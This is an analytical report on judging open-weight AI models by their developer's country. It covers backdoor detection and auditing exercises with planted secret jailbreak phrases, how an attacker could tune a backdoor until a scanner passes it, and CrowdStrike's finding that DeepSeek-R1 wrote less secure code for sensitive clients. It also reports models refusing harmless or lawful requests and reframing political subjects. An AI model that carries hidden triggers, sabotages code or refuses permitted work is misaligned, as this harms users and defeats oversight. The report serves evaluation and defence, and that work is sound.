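The American models had features of their own. Adding one in Llama turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority, though subtracting it had no clear effect. A feature in gpt-oss controlled refusals on copyright grounds, and increasing it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features because of earlier research, but they hadn't known about the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find things nobody was looking for.

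Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers had a language model describe the features, selected potentially concerning ones, and checked what those did. The results depended partly on chance and on how much of the dictionary they reserved. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their crosscoders and the American one in four, while narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan appeared in two or three.

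Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about how any feature arose. A developer might have deliberately trained it in, or the model might have learned it from its data. Either way, the behaviour isn't a backdoor, since anyone can see it by asking about Tiananmen Square. A crosscoder would probably miss a real backdoor if the trigger appeared nowhere in the 100 million pairs, because the feature for it would never activate.

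### Hiding a behaviour for others to find

Apart from the crosscoder results, most of the evidence for these methods comes from researchers looking for behaviours they had planted themselves. Auditing exercises are a fairer test, because one team hides a behaviour and another looks for it. The two models with secret jailbreak phrases came from a 2024 competition that did this on a larger scale. Its organisers poisoned five Llama 2 models so that a different secret phrase made each one give harmful answers, and contestants tried to find the phrases.

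The competition's organisers told contestants what kind of thing to look for, which real evaluators rarely know. In alignment auditing, auditors get a model without being told what is wrong with it. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this as feasible but labour-intensive. Evaluators probably could not do it for every popular derivative, but they could for a model that a government planned to use widely.

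A useful exercise would also include models with nothing hidden in them, because auditors who know that every model contains a secret will keep looking until they find something. Tanveer's scanner shows how easily a clean model can look suspicious. The exercise should also include models that had the behaviour from early in training, because an evaluator would have no clean original to compare them against.

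### Would publishing the training data help?

An evaluator with access to the training data could look for the cause of a hidden behaviour instead of its traces. Few developers give that access. Zingg and colleagues list DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among models with closed data and training pipelines, along with Meta's Llama 4 and France's Mistral Large 3. Exceptions include Switzerland's Apertus and the OLMo models from Ai2, an American research institute.

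Even full publication of the training data might not expose a dishonest developer who published clean data and released weights trained on something else. The published data may also be incomplete. Some developers publish a list of web addresses whose contents can change, and many use text written by other models, whose hidden traits the new model may inherit.

Attested training would close part of this gap. The developer trains the model inside a protected area of the hardware, which takes a cryptographic measurement of the code it loads and signs that measurement with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer. The training code records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Anyone can then check that the published code produced the published weights from the published data, and the developer can't change the code, data or weights without invalidating the signed report.

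So far, researchers have shown this only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Zingg and colleagues think those limits may soon disappear because protected areas now extend to graphics processors. Users would still have to trust the chip manufacturer and the security of its hardware. If a Chinese developer trained on Chinese chips, users would have to trust a second company under the same government.

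Attestation also doesn't show that the data is harmless. A few hundred poisoned documents among trillions of tokens would pass through an honest developer's fully attested training run. Attestation would, however, force a dishonest developer to put the poison somewhere outsiders could look for it, and would leave a record if they found it. Zingg and colleagues suggest also having the developer commit to a dataset in advance, then using public random numbers to choose which parts to train on and in what order. The developer might then need to add more poison to ensure that enough of it was used, which would make it easier to find.

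### What a clean scan entitles an evaluator to say

How much a clean scan should reassure someone depends on how worried they were beforehand and how often the scanner misses. If p is the prior probability of a backdoor, m is the share of backdoors the scanner misses, and f is its false-alarm rate, then:

P(backdoor | clean scan) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a scanner that performs as Microsoft's did, missing 12% of backdoors and raising no false alarms. A clean scan reduces the probability to about 0.12%, but only for fixed-output backdoors like the ones in the test. If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors the evaluator worries about, the overall miss rate rises to 56% and a clean scan reduces the probability only to about 0.56%. If the attacker had the scanner and kept adjusting the backdoor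 until it passed, a clean scan is almost no evidence against a backdoor.

A positive result is a good reason to investigate a model, but not to accuse its developer, because most flagged models could be clean. If one model in 1,000 on a public repository had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, fewer than 2% of flagged models would be backdoored. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to rule out a 5% false-positive rate.

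An evaluator can therefore report that a particular method found nothing in a particular file, and that it caught a stated share of certain planted backdoors in models of a stated size, but can't conclude that the model has no hidden behaviours. Applying that detection rate to Kimi K3 would be a considerable extrapolation, because Kimi K3 is 200 times larger than the largest model in Microsoft's test.

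The result also stops applying once someone modifies the file. In Tanveer's tests, rounding the weights to 8 bits stopped three working backdoors from producing their full output. A scan of a model compressed this way could therefore find nothing while the original still has a working backdoor.

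## Behaviour linked to a model's country

A developer's country could affect how a model behaves without anyone planting a backdoor. For example, a developer might train a model to follow its government's line on Taiwan, and that training might also change the model's answers on other subjects. Researchers have looked for three kinds of effect. Censorship is withholding help or information for political reasons. Slant is giving an answer that favours one side. Security harm is output that leaves the user less safe, such as code that hackers can break into. A model can have any of these problems without the others, so a study of one doesn't show whether a model has the other two.

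### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim of security harm comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested whether politically sensitive words make R1 write worse code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) explains that the company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as database access and web development. It then added a few words to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, to say whom the code was for. The client might be a financial institution based in Taiwan or a healthcare provider run by Uyghurs, details that had nothing to do with the tasks.

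CrowdStrike ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with nothing added, for a total of 30,250 responses per model. It ran the downloaded R1 weights, so the filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). That model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when compared with a person's grades for 85 of the responses.

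*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports that 19% of R1's code was vulnerable when nothing was added to the prompt, compared with 16% for a Western open-weight model. R1's figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt specified that the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

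R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its private reasoning and then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike had added no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights and would remain if R1 were self-hosted.

### Is the Tibet result more than chance?

The rise from 19% to 27.2% is 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is a generous description of a relative rise of 43%. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses, so the comparison uses a small part of the 30,250. If all the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much it would vary by chance) would be:

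√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375, or 3.75 percentage points

The rise is about 2.2 times that. In a single comparison, chance would produce an increase this large about 1.4% of the time, so the result would be decent evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only this client. But it tested 120 versions against the baseline, so one or two would probably show such an increase even if the added words had no effect. Uren suspects CrowdStrike picked an especially bad case, since it gives no vulnerability rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet.

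The broader claim about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong rests on more data. Judging from CrowdStrike's list of added phrases, each place or group appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, which gives about 3,000 responses for each. In a sample of that size, a rise of only three percentage points would be nearly three standard errors. CrowdStrike says these effects were statistically significant but doesn't publish their size, so readers can't tell whether they are large enough to matter to a programmer.

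The check on the AI judge has a similar weakness, because it used 85 human grades, fewer than one per version of the prompt. That is enough to show that the judge was fairly accurate overall, but not to show whether it was equally accurate on code for Tibet and code for a client with no stated location.

CrowdStrike also built a more elaborate example by asking R1 to create a website for a Uyghur community. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its administration page without logging in. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request, and much milder ones when it asked for a football fan club's site. It doesn't say how many times it ran each request, and it had deliberately put many triggers in the Uyghur prompt.

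### Sabotage or a side effect?

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code is a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". That training might teach the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the model might then behave badly in general when they appear in a prompt. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others.

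Earlier figures from the same research give this explanation some support. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that about 23% of DeepSeek's ordinary code was flawed, compared with over 42% when the client was Islamic State. DeepSeek also refused 61% of the Islamic State requests. Many governments besides China's are hostile to Islamic State, so the model may write worse code for any client it has learned to regard as bad. If so, an American model might do the same to clients it has learned to regard as bad. CrowdStrike ran its prompts on Western models too, but it published only their baseline rates, so its report doesn't show whether they behave this way.

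CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But it published its study design and rejected the most alarming explanation, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have had little reason to do.

### An attempt to repeat it

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the researcher gersonkroiz describes trying to reproduce the result with a colleague. They ran 20 tasks five times each with two of CrowdStrike's triggers and with a neutral control, and saw no noticeable difference. They again saw no difference when they tried a simpler yes-or-no grader, and then 282 samples from a public benchmark that detects flaws with conventional software instead of an AI judge.

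This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's finding than it may seem. If R1's true rates of vulnerable code were 19% without a trigger and 27.2% with one, a comparison with 100 responses on each side would miss the difference about 70% of the time. The first AI judge also rated 85% of the control code as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The researchers say they lack a security background and that CrowdStrike left out details they needed.

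Their results on refusals are harder to reconcile with CrowdStrike's. On realistic software problems, R1 kept working for a company that promoted Falun Gong and began refusing only when they called the group terrorists. The tasks and prompts differed, so the 45% figure may depend a good deal on wording.

No one seems to have published a full replication on a newer DeepSeek model. The closest result is Arghire's report that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for a US defence contractor. Because the trigger and the company are both different, this makes the general worry more plausible but doesn't confirm the Tibet result.

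### Refusals about China

The evidence for political censorship is much stronger. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

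| Models | Set in China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain the gap, because nothing else in the request changed. The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the organising requests even when the aim was to support the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in censorship on Chinese social media, where officials worry more about people organising than about criticism.

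Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused this, since the models also differ in training data and design. They also counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals, so a downloaded copy of a model might refuse less often. A broader comparison was inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but randomly reassigning the models' nationalities produced a difference at least that large 24% of the time. Leaving out two permissive American models eliminated the 18.4-point difference.

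Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government with prompts on similar Western subjects. For example, he matched Tiananmen Square with the shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models that gave usable results, 29 treated the two sets about equally. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had the largest gaps, each censoring the Chinese subjects 74 points more than the Western ones. Amazon's Nova, an American model, came next with a gap of 38 points, well above those of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

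Frank had first run the screen with only eight prompts. When he used 32, the gap for Moonshot's Kimi K2 fell from 88 points to 9, and the gap for a DeepSeek model fell from 75 to −3. ERNIE had seemed to censor Western subjects more in the eight-prompt run. With so few prompts, one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points, so a journalist or buyer who runs a quick test could easily reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

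### From refusing to reframing

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. A model can instead give a fluent answer that follows the official account, for example by describing a detention camp in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this reframing in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They tested nine models that read images, mostly with photographs of politically sensitive subjects, and collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English.

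The seven Chinese models reframed 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for a French model and an American one. With only two non-Chinese models, the difference was not statistically significant in a model-level test after correction for multiple tests. But the gap was much wider on sensitive images (18.4% versus 5.9%) than on harmless ones (3.5% versus 0.4%), which suggests that the gap reflects politics and not just weaker models.

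Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, reframing rose from 4.8% to 33.0% while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. Frank found something similar in Qwen's text models. The September 2024 version refused one of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and the April 2025 version refused four. Two versions from February 2026 refused none but got the maximum score for following the Party's account. An evaluator who counted only refusals would conclude that Qwen had become more open.

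The four image models also differ in size, and the last has a new design, so Yang and colleagues can't conclude that Alibaba changed its political training. Both studies also rely on AI judges, which can overcount or undercount. The judges in Frank's study flagged two to three times as much political evasion as human graders did, while those in Yang and colleagues' study missed more than half of the reframing that a majority of human experts saw.

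Every model that Yang and colleagues tested, including the French and American ones, reframed more in Chinese than in English. CAISI found the same language effect in DeepSeek's V3.1. Some of the effect probably comes from Chinese-language text on the web, which a developer anywhere might use. Testing a model only in English will therefore tend to underestimate the problem, whoever made it.

### InfoOps Bench

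*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will write social media posts for a foreign propaganda campaign. It gives each model claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources to turn into posts. A model that refuses might be resisting propaganda or just avoiding politics. To tell these apart, the benchmark also includes 50 neutral facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests.

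The table gives the share of requests for which each model wrote a post with the claim intact. It covers eight of the 19 models in July 2026. The drops are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | Developer's country | Neutral facts | Critical of China | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% | 55 |
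| GLM-5.2 | China | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 91% | 86% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 70% | 83% | −14 |
| Ministral 14B | France | 96% | 98% | −3 |

Ten of the 19 models dropped by less than 10 points. The three models with the largest drops are all Chinese, but GLM-5.2, also Chinese, did better than any of the GPT-5.6 models. A buyer worried about this kind of censorship would learn more from testing GLM-5.2 than from knowing that its developer, Z.ai, is based in Beijing.

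Part of Kimi K3's drop in compliance comes from Moonshot's service, which blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Excluding those prompts raises the model's compliance from 24% to about 33%, so most of the drop remains. Someone running the weights themselves wouldn't have Moonshot's filter, though the model might still refuse some of the blocked prompts.

Chinese models also differed widely in other tests. Frank's human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to sensitive questions in Chinese and in none of the answers from Z.ai's GLM-4-9B, which was accurate 88% of the time. All six Chinese models failed the ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), but MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none.

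### Slants in American, European and other models

These studies are less informative about other countries' models because the researchers mostly chose subjects that are sensitive in China. Quelle and colleagues have no matching set of claims critical of the United States or France. Frank asked about embarrassing episodes in Western history, but his five-point scale runs from neutral to Chinese Communist Party propaganda, so it has no score for an answer that excuses the American government. A low score on these tests shows that a model doesn't follow the Chinese line, but the model could still be biased in other ways.

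There is some evidence of national slants in American models. The ones in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 22.9% of political requests set in China but none of the same requests set in democracies, using cities such as Washington and Atlanta. Protecting users may explain the refusals, since organising a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Atlanta, but the models still treated people differently by country. Claude Opus 5 wrote posts criticising China more readily than posts stating neutral facts. Quelle and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that it has no China filter, but it is also an imbalance that a critic in Beijing could fairly point out.

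Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for American superiority in Llama. The feature shows what the model can be made to write, but not how often the model writes it unprompted. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hartmann and others that ChatGPT leaned left-libertarian and pro-environmental.

A slant can also favour a company's owner. Uren gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren points out that this is a reason to doubt Grok's answers on subjects that affect Musk's interests.

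American models can also have a Chinese slant. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. When asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China, 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, and 0.03 in English. The choice of script made almost no difference on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

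Ko can't say where Bolt's position comes from. NVIDIA lists data generated by Chinese models among its training material, so Bolt may have learned the position from that data. It may also have learned it from the web, where Ko found that passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in traditional characters. NVIDIA tested for unwanted bias only in English, and Bolt's answer in English was very different.

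Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, scores models by how closely they match the constitutional position of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. Someone who disputes that position would see the opposite bias in some of the same answers. The wording of the question also strongly affects the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Bolt's score fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

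The main evidence on European models concerns weak safeguards. InfoOps Bench included three small models from France's Mistral, and none showed a meaningful drop on China-critical claims. But they wrote usable posts for 88–91% of the propaganda claims, and in more than 60% of their responses they made the claim worse, for instance by inventing details. That makes them useful to propagandists from any country. InfoOps Bench was not designed to test whether they favour French or European positions.

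A better test would vary the country and the language separately, because either could explain why a model answers differently about America in English and China in Chinese. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) did this for dangerous requests, using American and South Korean settings in both English and Korean. When the requests included jailbreaks, models generally helped less in Korean, while the effect of the setting varied by model. Without jailbreaks, the language effect shrank for closed models, and open models helped more in Korean than in English. Researchers could use the same method to look for national slants in models from any country.

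### Does censorship predict security harm?

According to Uren, Representative Darin LaHood said CrowdStrike's report showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". His claim goes well beyond the evidence. CrowdStrike's findings concern R1 and a smaller model distilled from it. The company could not establish why the code was less secure, and it thought sabotage was unlikely.

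CrowdStrike suggests that political training made the code worse, which would link the two problems. If that is right, a heavily censored model deserves extra security testing. Its code can't be assumed insecure without that testing, because nobody has shown that more heavily censored models generally write less secure code. Liu and colleagues tested refusals, and Yang and colleagues tested descriptions of images, but neither group examined code.

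Good results on political questions don't guarantee safety either. GLM-5.2 hardly censored criticism of China, but it wrote posts for 76% of the propaganda claims in InfoOps Bench, and it never refused to help write an exploit in CAISI's tests.

How much each problem matters depends on what the model is used for. A school that uses a model to teach history should worry a lot about slant, and a Tibetan charity that wants a model to build its website should worry about refusals. A company that uses a model to sort invoices can probably ignore both, but it still needs to know whether the model is easy to hijack.

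### What derivatives inherit

People who dislike a Chinese model's politics often download an "uncensored" version, made by the same abliteration that removes refusals to help with hacking. Ko tested whether this works on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in Cohere's upload incident. The original refused 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the 1989 protests, and the abliterated version never refused. But the abliterated version still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with probabilities only slightly lower than the original's (0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified characters and 0.80 in English). It also still used official Chinese names for the protests as if they were neutral.

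Abliteration shifted Qwen's answers towards Taiwan's position overall, especially on questions about 1989. But it targets refusals, not slant, and a one-sided answer about Taiwan involves no refusal. Ko tested only two pairs of heavily compressed models, so other derivatives may behave differently.

Frank tried to remove the political behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with sensitive Chinese subjects. Across three models combined, the share of accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53%, with 32 responses in each condition. The method damaged Qwen3-8B's knowledge, and the model began describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square. A company that edits a model this way should check that the new answers are true as well as uncensored.

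Distillation can also pass on political behaviour, even to a model with an American base. CrowdStrike ran its coding test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. The distilled model showed much the same biases as R1, and often more extreme ones. This is evidence that a model can pick up such behaviour from another model's answers alone, though CrowdStrike doesn't give separate figures for the distilled model.

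For slant, at least, a short system prompt is a partial remedy. Ko gave the abliterated Qwen a four-sentence prompt stating that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that Beijing's claims are not facts. On a scale from −1 (Beijing's position) to +1 (Taiwan's), its score in simplified characters rose from −0.15 to +0.95. Ko notes that a prompt asserting the opposite would presumably work just as well, so a deployer could shift a model's answers on Taiwan either way without changing the weights.

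## The arguments over whether national origin should count

Evaluators can measure how a model answers questions about Taiwan, no matter where its developer is based. The dispute over national origin is mostly about risks that are harder to measure, such as a backdoor that a government ordered a developer to plant. Some people would give every model the same tests, some would test models from certain countries more heavily, and some would exclude those models even if they passed.

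### Three positions

Both supporters of more testing and opponents of bans argue for equal treatment. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that all models, open or closed, foreign or domestic, should have to pass a single safety review before entering the American market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The test results alone would determine whether a model could be sold, whether it was Chinese or American.

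Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. He opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He does think nationality matters for access to advanced chips, which he wants to keep out of China because his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its own army and police. Anthropic has an interest in this debate because closed-model developers stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out.

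*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues for extra scrutiny of Chinese models. It accepts that any capable model without good safeguards is risky, but argues that the most significant risks come from a Chinese political system that tolerates no independent centres of power. It recommends that the US government publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of release and set up a classified programme for attacking the models in tests. Three days is enough to run public benchmarks and try known jailbreaks, but far too short for a serious search for hidden behaviours. Those behaviours are the best reason to single out Chinese models, so the classified programme would have to search for them.

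Under Representative John Moolenaar's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, a model could come off a federal blacklist only if officials certified that no foreign adversary had produced it, regardless of its test results. In a statement that PYMNTS quoted, Moolenaar said that "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government", citing the consequences of a compromise. This is a reasonable argument for the most sensitive networks, where even a small remaining risk may be too much and other models are available. It is a much weaker argument for a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that, according to Just Security, would ban imports of all Chinese models, because the ban would also affect users with very little to lose, such as a bakery that uses Qwen to write menus.

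### Can Beijing compel a developer?

The legal argument for counting origin relies mainly on China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" in accordance with the law.

*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) explains how the Chinese law could affect a company. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand help. Articles 16 and 17 let them question people, examine files and commandeer communications equipment and buildings. The law does not explicitly allow anyone to refuse. It penalizes obstructing intelligence work without distinguishing obstruction from failure to help, and it has no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

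The scope of the duty is less clear. The law's drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist but kept "organisations", and Tanner doubts that the change gives companies much practical relief. The law also never properly defines "intelligence work", though it mostly describes it as collecting information. A demand for DeepSeek's customer records would easily fit that description. An order to train a backdoor into DeepSeek's next model fits less obviously, although a backdoor that leaked documents would also collect information.

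Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law, writes in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* that China's secret police are free to ignore any law when they think it desirable. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* similarly describes the 2017 law as codifying existing practice, but also as containing new principles. If Cohen is right, neither a narrow reading of Article 7 nor its repeal should reassure anyone.

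The same pressure can apply to people outside Chinese companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's laws may compel Chinese nationals working there for American firms to help its intelligence services. An American developer with engineers in Beijing could therefore have some of the same exposure as DeepSeek, and a rule based on where developers are headquartered would miss it.

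A government that has the power to order a backdoor may not want one. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China argue that Beijing is spreading open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them. A single proven backdoor would badly damage that plan, and the published weights would be permanent evidence that anyone could examine. Spying through a hosted service is safer because the operator can target one customer and then undo the change.

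A government might still risk planting a backdoor if it planned to use it only once, in a war, or thought it could blame a training accident. The argument over Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing suggests that that excuse would be hard to disprove.

### The Huawei analogy

American critics often compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House committees note that the House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. But small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

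The comparison with Huawei's equipment is a useful warning about dependence. The committees add that models are harder to trace than equipment, because people can rename them and build them into other products. But the committees estimate that replacing a model can take months, compared with the years they describe for Huawei's equipment. A company that designs its software to work with several models could presumably switch faster.

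The comparison works less well for sabotage. Network equipment has to be connected and needs software updates from its maker, so a router that passes inspection could later receive malicious code. Downloaded weights can run on a computer with no internet connection, and the developer can't change them remotely. As long as the file's hash matches that of the file evaluators tested, the company is running the same model.

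The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, has a similar limitation as a precedent. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by the same author as *Red Lines*, explains that the Commerce Department judged Kaspersky's software an unacceptable risk however well it performed, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and the software had privileged access to users' computers. The comparison is fair for a coding agent that can read and edit a company's entire codebase, but a model that sorts text offline has no such access.

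Being able to inspect weights also gives limited reassurance, because nobody can yet read them the way an engineer reads a router's source code. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that having the weights can't prove a backdoor is absent, but stresses that it isn't accusing any Chinese model of containing one. A company that adopts every new version of Qwen is in effect accepting vendor updates, so it needs to test each one.

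### What a clean test is worth

The calculation for a clean result from Microsoft's scanner also makes this disagreement more precise. Let p again be the probability of a backdoor before testing, and let s be the share of backdoors that the test detects. If the test never raises a false alarm, the formula becomes:

P(backdoor | clean test) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose an evaluator gives a foreign model a 2% chance of having a backdoor and a domestic model a 0.2% chance. All the numbers here, including the detection rates, are invented to show how the calculation works.

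| Model | Before testing | After a clean weak test (s = 20%) | After a clean strong test (s = 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 2% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| Domestic | 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.002% |

A clean test multiplies the odds of a backdoor, p / (1 − p), by 1 − s. It does this to both models, so the foreign model's odds remain about 10 times the domestic model's. In that sense, testing never removes the reason to prefer the domestic model, but it makes that reason much less important. The two probabilities differ by about 1.4 percentage points after the weak test and about 0.02 percentage points after the strong one.

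A buyer might accept any model with less than a 0.5% chance of a backdoor. With the weak test, that buyer would accept only the domestic model, but with the strong test, the buyer could accept both. Origin therefore matters most where tests are weakest, but only if the two starting probabilities differ.

A stricter buyer, such as an agency with very valuable secrets, will accept only a 0.1% chance. It should reject both models after the weak test, because buying American can't make up for poor testing.

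The calculation also shows that the opposing camps are closer than their slogans suggest. People who want the same standard for every model could mean the same test or the same remaining risk. If the foreign model's starting probability is higher, it needs a stronger test to reach the same remaining risk, which is what supporters of extra scrutiny want. With the invented numbers, a foreign model that passed a test with a detection rate of about 90% would be as safe as an untested domestic model. Exclusion makes sense when no available test is good enough, but it should end if a good enough test appears, and Moolenaar's bill makes no allowance for that.

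The table assumes that the test detects backdoors equally well in both models. This favours the foreign model, because a government working with a skilled developer could probably hide a backdoor better than an outsider could. That difference in ability can matter more than a difference in the desire to plant backdoors. If the strong test caught 99% of backdoors in the domestic model but only 80% of those in the foreign one, the probability of a backdoor after a clean test would be 0.002% for the domestic model and 0.4% for the foreign one, or about 200 times as high.

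Nobody has a reliable way to choose the starting probabilities. There is no confirmed case of a government backdooring an open-weight model, so any estimate has to come from a judgement about governments and companies. An evaluator could try several values and see whether the decision changes. If the evaluator would reject the foreign model only after assuming it is 50 times as likely as the domestic one to have a backdoor, origin is a poor reason to reject it.

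### How much origin matters for each risk

Origin matters very little for misuse, because evaluators can directly measure how much a model helps an attacker, and an attacker will use whichever model works best.

DeepSeek's poor results on hijacking in 2025 are a reason for some suspicion of a new Chinese model that nobody has tested. Once someone has tested it, the result should largely replace that suspicion, as it did for GLM-5.2. A developer's earlier models are also a better guide to its new model than the average for its country.

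The case for considering national origin is strongest for hidden behaviours, because tests for them are weak, especially when the developer built them in from the start, and a government may be able to influence that developer. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A 1.6% chance of a backdoor would be tolerable in a recipe app but alarming in a tool that summarises intelligence reports.

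The server operator's country matters directly for data exposure. The legal argument is strongest here because an intelligence agency only has to ask for existing records, rather than persuade engineers to sabotage a product and keep quiet about it for years.

### Objections to using origin

Critics call origin a crude proxy for security. In Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer says there is "nothing intrinsic in the weights" that will compromise a user. HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoors or vulnerabilities specific to its country of origin. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that supporters of restrictions offer little or no evidence of a threat.

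Martin is right that being Chinese doesn't make weights dangerous, but people who think origin should count are worried about who trained the weights and under what pressure. A search that finds nothing should reduce that worry only as far as its detection rate justifies. However, they could say this after any number of clean searches, so they should also say what result would change their minds.

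Derivative models make national origin hard to define. Cursor, an American company, built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Slashdot. Hugging Face investigated its breach with a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had compressed, which Brookings describes as NVIDIA's model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese labs, in turn, first built on Meta's Llama.

A government could reply by counting every model built on a Chinese one as Chinese. That would be consistent, but it would cover a great many American products and work only if companies knew and disclosed what their models were built on.

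Outsiders can also poison a model from any country, as the experiments with 250 malicious documents suggest, but a developer has far more control over a model than someone posting web pages does. War on the Rocks reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had flagged over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, a public repository, though a suspicious file isn't necessarily malicious.

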